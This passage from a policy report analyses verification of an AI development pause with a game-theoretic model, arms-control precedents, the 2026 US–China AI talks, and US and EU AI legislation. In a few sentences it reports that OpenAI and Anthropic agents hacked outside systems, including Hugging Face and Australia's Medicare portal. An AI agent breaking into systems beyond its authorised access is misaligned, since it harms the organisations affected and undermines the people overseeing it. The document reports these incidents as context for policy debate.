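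Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their cases. United Nations inspectors needed wide access to confirm that Iraq had no banned weapons, but the same access could reveal how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

An inspector who reads an AI company's training code could learn methods that took years to develop, and one who sees what a data centre is working on could learn about military projects that share its chips. Hardware checks expose less. Rivals can already see large data centres from space, and a seal or a power meter can show whether chips are running without showing what they compute. But if a state wants proof that no forbidden training is taking place, inspectors need to know something about the work itself, which again risks exposing secrets.

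### How fast a breach must come to light

In Gan's simulation, a follower country has 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. Gan uses the same two countries to study when an agreement would hold. Under the agreement, both countries stop advancing AI capability for 36 months and continue their safety research.

A 12-month joint pause is hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone: the global risk of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 29. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 percent if the first country to finish removes the danger from the other, but only to 79 percent if both programmes run to the end.

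Each government could gain by secretly restarting AI development. Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, and the two countries split the value of control equally unless one of them breaks out. Gan sets the chance of survival at 90 percent if both pause, 80 percent if one advances and 60 percent if both advance, and subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff for advancing and 0.2 for pausing.

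| What a state does | What its rival does | Calculation | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both states would race. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other state restarts and the cheating state gets only 1.0, the value of a race. If they don't, the cheating state gets 3.2. With a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. When the follower cheats, discovery is timely if it comes before the follower catches up with the leader.

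The other state must also be willing to carry out the response. Here it would be, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6.

Finally, both states must want to sign. Pausing together gives each state a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, so neither will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than that. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter a breakout reduces each state's payoff by 0.86, so both gain from the agreement.

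A 32 percent chance of discovery is not very reassuring, since a breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. It is enough to sustain the agreement only if governments decide by average results, and a cautious government might demand a much higher chance. By Gan's formula, each state would have to give up about 5.2 to cut a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

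### The agreement clock

Deterrence takes more effort as the pause goes on. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and in the example their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later moves faster, so inspectors have less time to find it and must look harder.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the agreement still pay? |
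|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. After that, at least one state would rather race than pay for the inspections. The leader is still exactly as far ahead as it was on the first day, so it cannot tell from the size of its lead how much time it has to respond.

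If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last through month 31.8. By then, the restart planned for month 36 is too close for a secret programme to catch up first, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worthwhile even on the first day.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
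| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| Both are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Close rivals find it hardest to agree. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If both states are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the state that cheats ahead, and an agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. The prospects for a US–China pause would therefore depend partly on how much computing power China could use.

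A shared safety programme helps because it makes complying safer without making cheating any safer. It prolongs the agreement as long as it raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 percent. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could also slow that growth by limiting new data centres. This should prolong cooperation, which ends sooner when computing power grows faster.

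### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs as an illustration and acknowledges that no evidence supports particular values for survival and control. The monitoring cost also covers only resources, so it leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. If having its secrets exposed harmed each state as much as the inspections cost, the total cost would double and the agreement could not start.

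The threat to restart may also be weaker than the example suggests. In Gan's wider simulation, a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At those odds, the leader would rather stay paused and let the follower pass it than race, and the follower can work this out. The leader's threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the agreement is worthwhile only from then until month 10.4. Governments that consider a race nearly suicidal would need another penalty for cheating, such as sanctions.

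Cheating may, however, be less tempting than the payoffs imply. If the follower breaks the agreement at the start and the leader does not respond, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower therefore benefits only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to coerce its rival. Even when the agreement is worthwhile, a mutual race remains stable, so each government will comply only if it expects the other to do so.

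### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A country that didn't join could have kept making CFCs and sold them to members. The treaty therefore barred members from buying CFCs from non-members and provided for similar bans on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost access to more of the market.

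The threat was credible because carrying it out cost members little and protected their producers from outside competition. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to cover their costs. By 2009, every UN member state had joined. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile.

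Verification was weaker because governments reported their own production. In 2018, atmospheric scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could survive six years of undetected cheating, but cheating might cause an AI agreement to fail within months.

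CFCs also had affordable substitutes, but frontier AI has no equivalent substitute. The closest match to the Montreal trade limits would be to deny chips and rented computing power to countries outside an agreement. This could persuade countries that depend on imports to join, but it would do less to persuade China, which has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent attributes the low orders to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind.

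### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president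 Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, seventeen years after the ban took effect.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was cheating too. A treaty without inspections could not correct that belief, so even a government that preferred mutual restraint had a reason to cheat.

Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing defence and commercial secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Biology is a discouraging precedent for AI because the same equipment can serve peaceful and forbidden purposes. But training frontier models requires facilities much larger than a weapons laboratory, so inspectors would have a better chance of finding it. Research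 on algorithms is closer to the biological case.

### US–Soviet missile limits

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. They chose launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile, so both countries added more and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on the computation used in AI training runs would similarly push developers to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

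Satellites could also catch some breaches. In 1983, the United States spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a separate treaty on missile defences banned it. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989, and it later dismantled the radar. The delay did little harm, since one radar could not stop thousands of American warheads. A 1989 US government assessment that Gan cites treats collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. A breakout from an AI agreement might leave far less time for the last two.

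The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles needed closer inspection, because satellites could not see what a factory was making. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The inspectors could examine large objects that left the plant but could not wander around inside, so each country could show that it was complying without revealing everything. By 1991, they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. A device that measured the power and data entering an AI data centre might allow a similar compromise, if engineers could make it reliable and hard to tamper with.

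The 1987 treaty eventually failed because the United States had no good response to what it saw as a Russian violation. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It could not persuade Russia to comply, and withdrew in 2019.

### A treaty, a long pause or the threat of sabotage

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty that would let companies keep developing models but require strict oversight above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models and each company's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments could start with measures that are already practical and tighten the rules as research improves.

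This treaty would require states to give up less than a long pause would, so they should find it easier to accept. Its weak point is the decision to stop, because the institutes would have to judge danger from immature tests, and a government might ignore a verdict that would make it lose its lead. The treaty would work best against a careless company whose government wanted it to comply.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is more ambitious. Gan summarises it as a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to avoid a race to superintelligence. The two countries would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

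Plan A covers algorithms as well as hardware, so a programme would be harder to keep secret. But transparency about research could also help a rival more than any other kind of openness. The pause would last 60 months, over three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. To last that long, it would probably need much cheaper monitoring, verified safety research or a limit on new chips.

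Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a signed agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Every state would hold back because it expected this response.

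Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs no inspectors and little trust. It could also solve one problem in Gan's game, because a state that feared a race too much to restart its own programme might still disrupt its rival's. However, the states would not have agreed on a limit, so one might attack a project that the other considered ordinary research. The attacker would have to find the project through spying, before its owner copied the model to places the attacker could not reach. A state that expected sabotage would hide and protect its data centres, which would make later inspections harder. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could also start a war.

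Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing to build AGI, note that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. The threat of sabotage might deter a state only until that state could defend against it. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a replacement for one.

### The US–China talks of 2026

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he urged President Trump to support AI safeguards and that Trump resisted curbs.

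The two leaders settled for smaller steps. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November.

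An incident channel could be valuable because a prompt warning could prevent misunderstandings. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for a US government operation. But a channel does not restrict what either country builds. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and both kept building missiles. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the US-China channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

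Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, hoped the November round would go further. It proposed that the two countries define which risks count as serious and set rules on which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to do so. Consequences for failing to report would make the channel more like a binding rule. Wallstreetcn published the commentary as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss").

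Public accounts leave it unclear whether the formal November round took place. On 10 November, secretary of state Marco Rubio said the two sides had held technical-level talks but had nothing to announce, according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). At about the same time, Bessent said that work on a new round had begun and that the governments were setting up direct channels for warnings, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A commentary by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), still carried a note that the round was due that month. None of these accounts gives a result.

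Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", AsiaOne reported. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves an AI system's plan in a few seconds is "involved". Outsiders would also find compliance very hard to check, because the evidence is inside each country's military command.

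Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the leaders could reach it. Neither country has to slow its AI companies or admit inspectors. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

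## How political windows open, and which AI rules got through them

A treaty on AI would bind American companies only through US law, and Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of frontier models, though California, New York and the European Union have. In September 2026, Congress had at least six bills to choose from, and the heads of four leading AI companies had just endorsed a slower pace. Congress still broke for the November election without passing any of the bills. Political scientists have long studied why legislatures act on a danger at some times and not at others.

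### Three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why US officials take up some subjects and neglect others. He drew on 247 interviews over four years with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in health and transport. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run largely independently of one another.

In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should fix, for example because a statistic worsens or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists draft and criticise proposals, and most are dropped. Those that survive are workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to vote for them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised groups and changes in who holds office.

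A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Somebody has to bring the three together, usually a person who has promoted the same proposal for years. The proposal often comes before the problem. In one of Kingdon's examples, supporters of urban public transport presented it first as a remedy for traffic jams, then for air pollution and later for energy shortages. Some windows open on a schedule, for example after an election or when an old law expires. Others open without warning, which seldom leaves time to write a good bill from scratch.

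Observers can easily fit this account to any law that has passed, because they can always find a problem, a proposal and some supporters. The theory is more useful when they use it beforehand to identify a missing stream.

### What a disaster can and cannot do

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies focusing events, which are one way that political windows open. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The people responsible therefore have little time to prepare their own account of it.

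Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected debate in Congress, and found that the size of the disaster only partly explained the effect. Congress had argued over oil spill liability since the 1970s, and passed an oil pollution law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Environmental groups were organised and the proposals already existed. Earthquake scientists and engineers also had proposals ready. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so members of Congress talked more about relief than prevention. Nuclear accidents drew plenty of attention, but the industry and its opponents were both well organised, and little new legislation followed.

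The AI incidents of summer 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were sudden and suggested worse to come, but they had few identifiable victims. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. AI policy also looks more like nuclear power than oil spills, since both sides have money and organisations.

### How a window closes

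Public attention fades even when the problem remains. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) describes a cycle in which the public discovers a problem and becomes alarmed, learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. A substitute measure can close a window sooner, because officials who have done something feel less pressure to do more. Organised opponents can delay a bill until attention fades or a substitute is adopted.

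Political windows also close when a legislative term ends. A US Congress lasts two years, and any bill it has not passed by the end dies. Members must then reintroduce the bill and start over.

The table applies these ideas to seven measures. "Politics" here means support from everyone whose consent the measure needed.

| Measure | Problem | Proposal | Politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Disputed, with no major incident | Ready | Legislature in favour, governor against | Vetoed |
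| Federal ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Differing state laws, which many did not see as a problem | Rewritten until the last days | Collapsed in the Senate | Removed, 99–1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More widely accepted | Ready and narrower | Present | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | More widely accepted | Ready, then narrowed | Present after changes | Law |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Recognised for cyberattacks | Voluntary | Present for voluntary measures only | Signed |
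| Warner's Senate bill, September 2026 | Recognised by many senators | Ready, with several rivals | Missing | Blocked |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI, 2023–24 | Recognised after ChatGPT | Added to an existing bill | Present, after a compromise | Law |

### California's veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. California's attorney general could have sued them over critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

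State senator Scott Wiener had an AI bill ready, and both houses of California's legislature passed it in August 2024. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms and several California Democrats in Congress. They could point out that no AI model had yet caused the kind of harm the bill described. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

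Newsom signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month and asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. In June 2025 the experts recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. This gave Wiener the outline of a bill the governor could accept, although Newsom's earlier steps had looked like a substitute that would end the matter.

### The 99–1 vote

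Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions must concern federal money, so senators tied the ban to broadband funding.

The ban's opponents had little in common besides opposing it. Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that it would give companies "free rein". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the ban by negotiating exceptions with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The exceptions included children's safety and a Tennessee law against copying an artist's voice with AI, which the country music industry had championed.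 Blackburn then withdrew her support. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it.

The exceptions had not satisfied the critics. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, one group warned that vague wording would let large companies challenge nearly any state law in court. A road safety group wanted states to keep their rules on self-driving vehicles, especially while no federal rules existed.

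On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI rules. Senators were less united than the count suggests. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the ban, so Cruz must have voted to remove it once he had lost. Senators who disagreed about what AI rules should contain could still agree that states should remain free to write some. The vote also created no duty for any AI company.

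### Two states pass narrower laws

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report serious risks, but it has no outside audit or shutdown requirement. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, equal to about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

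Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The danger had not become much more visible since 2024, but the new bill placed a lighter burden on the industry. It passed mainly because Wiener had removed the parts that would have constrained companies most, and several companies already published the kind of safety framework it required.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The original would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version dropped that ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and followed California's law more closely. It is stricter than California's law in one respect, requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours. New York also set up an office to oversee developers.

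A few days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, and it may have made state legislators more eager to act while they could.

### An order in place of a law

The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found made the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks much harder to dismiss. President Trump's June 2026 executive order addressed that danger through voluntary access to models before release. An executive order needs only the president's agreement, so a president can issue one even when Congress cannot pass a law. But a president generally cannot fine companies without authority from Congress, and the next president can revoke the order, as Trump did with President Biden's AI order.

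Amodei wanted the order to go further by requiring tests and letting the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By mid-September, three months later, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

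### September 2026 in Congress

The summer's incidents soon led to bills. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July on a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Pressure grew on 12 September, when Amodei's essay on pacing won the support of three rival companies' leaders within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) suggested that this might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, the president's adviser, said that unless the companies slowed down on their own, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

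Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. They cited the incidents and several whistleblowers, and asked for independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by government. The problem was on the agenda, and the policy stream held many competing proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) describe most of them.

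| Sponsors | Main provision |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat), House | Large developers publish safety frameworks; states may not regulate AI development for three years |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican), House | Powerful models need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | The Energy Department runs a programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
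| Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Models need a kill switch, which companies control |
| Sanders (independent), Senate | A ban on superintelligence |
| Warner and Schatz (Democrats), Senate | A federal board sets enforceable standards and sees models before release |

Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. The hardest dispute was over pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Including it could win a bill Republican votes but lose Democratic ones. Many Republicans wanted one national standard instead of what Cruz calls a patchwork. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was weak, and ARI's letter asked Congress to let states go further. Even the first draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill had met this objection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year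 preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Political will was also missing among national leaders. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could regulate themselves and the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings had met intransigence in Washington.

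The approaching recess and midterm elections further reduced the chance of a law. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had reached a standstill on their own bill.

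### One senator's objection

Later that day, Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). He requested unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, and Cruz objected (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

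The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release
- put safety plans in place
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat

Cruz thought this gave the board and the department too much power, and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk.

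Warner's bill was not about to become law when one man objected to it. It did not yet have a number, and the House speaker and the president opposed this kind of regulation. Nobody voted, so the objection does not show how many senators opposed the bill. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. In a newspaper article that same day, Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory tests before release.

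On the same afternoon, Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced their voluntary accord at the White House, which Republicans could cite in place of a law. Basu said the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. Johnson praised the companies' principles and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess".

Cruz supports some AI rules. He wrote the CHATBOT Act with Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill. It would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use of chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* records unanimous support in committee. The act had three advantages that a bill on frontier models lacks: bereaved parents had testified to the harm, the remedy was simple, and family accounts would not slow a US company in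 a race with China.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict duties for high-risk ones such as hiring tools, and had no rules for general-purpose models. EU governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made these models widely known among politicians. The Act was halfway through the legislative process, so lawmakers could add new duties to an existing bill.

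The EU AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models nearly failed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company. The European Parliament wanted binding rules, and both sides knew that the European election in June 2024 would interrupt the work. They reached a deal in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

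| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
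| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Most postponed duties for high-risk systems are due to apply |

In the EU, the political contest continued after the AI Act passed. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. By 2025, European leaders were more worried about falling behind in AI, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and lawmakers moved the main date to December 2027 and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. A long period between adoption and enforcement gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives opponents another chance to change the rules.

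The date for general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation. The powers took effect five years and three months after the proposal, during the incidents.

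On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both had disclosed hacking by their agents. The case could be hard to bring because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the Act does not cover one of the dangers that made people want such a law. Still, the Commission already had powers it could use, while senators were arguing about whether to create any.

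### What the polls measure

Most of the increase in Americans' unease about AI came between 2022 and 2023. In 2026, they talked about AI more at elections, and the discussion was mostly about data centres.

| Date | Poll | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | 38% are more concerned than excited about AI |
| August 2023 | Pew | 52% are |
| June 2025 | Pew | 50% are |
| May 2026 | Gallup | About 70% oppose an AI data centre in their own community |
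| October 2026 | AP-NORC | Most adults think AI is developing too fast |
| October 2026 | NBC News | 3% call AI data centres the country's most important issue |
| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | 56% call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote |

The last two figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A voter can name only one most important issue but can call many things a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found the same pattern in its own exit polls. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still mainly voted for Republicans.

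These questions don't cover whether voters want the government to test frontier models before release. Voters mainly fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Amodei sees opposition to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. A legislator could respond to either concern with a building moratorium or cheaper electricity without addressing the risk of losing control of AI.

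### Whether AI decided the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where their candidates had been tough on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The industry lost 39 or 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres (counts differ).

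Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, takes the exit polls and ballot measures as proof that data centres mattered a great deal. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is evidence against its view. The magazine attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, so that the issue no longer set anyone apart. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victory at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

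Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every sitting member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats were AI "boosters". This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also high, the losing members' records on AI may have made no difference.

Campaign spending is just as hard to interpret. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million from political groups focused on AI. Groups that favoured safety rules or were hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. Two of the groups hostile to the industry opposed 11 candidates between them. All 11 lost, but in a landslide a group can achieve such a record by opposing candidates who were going to lose anyway.

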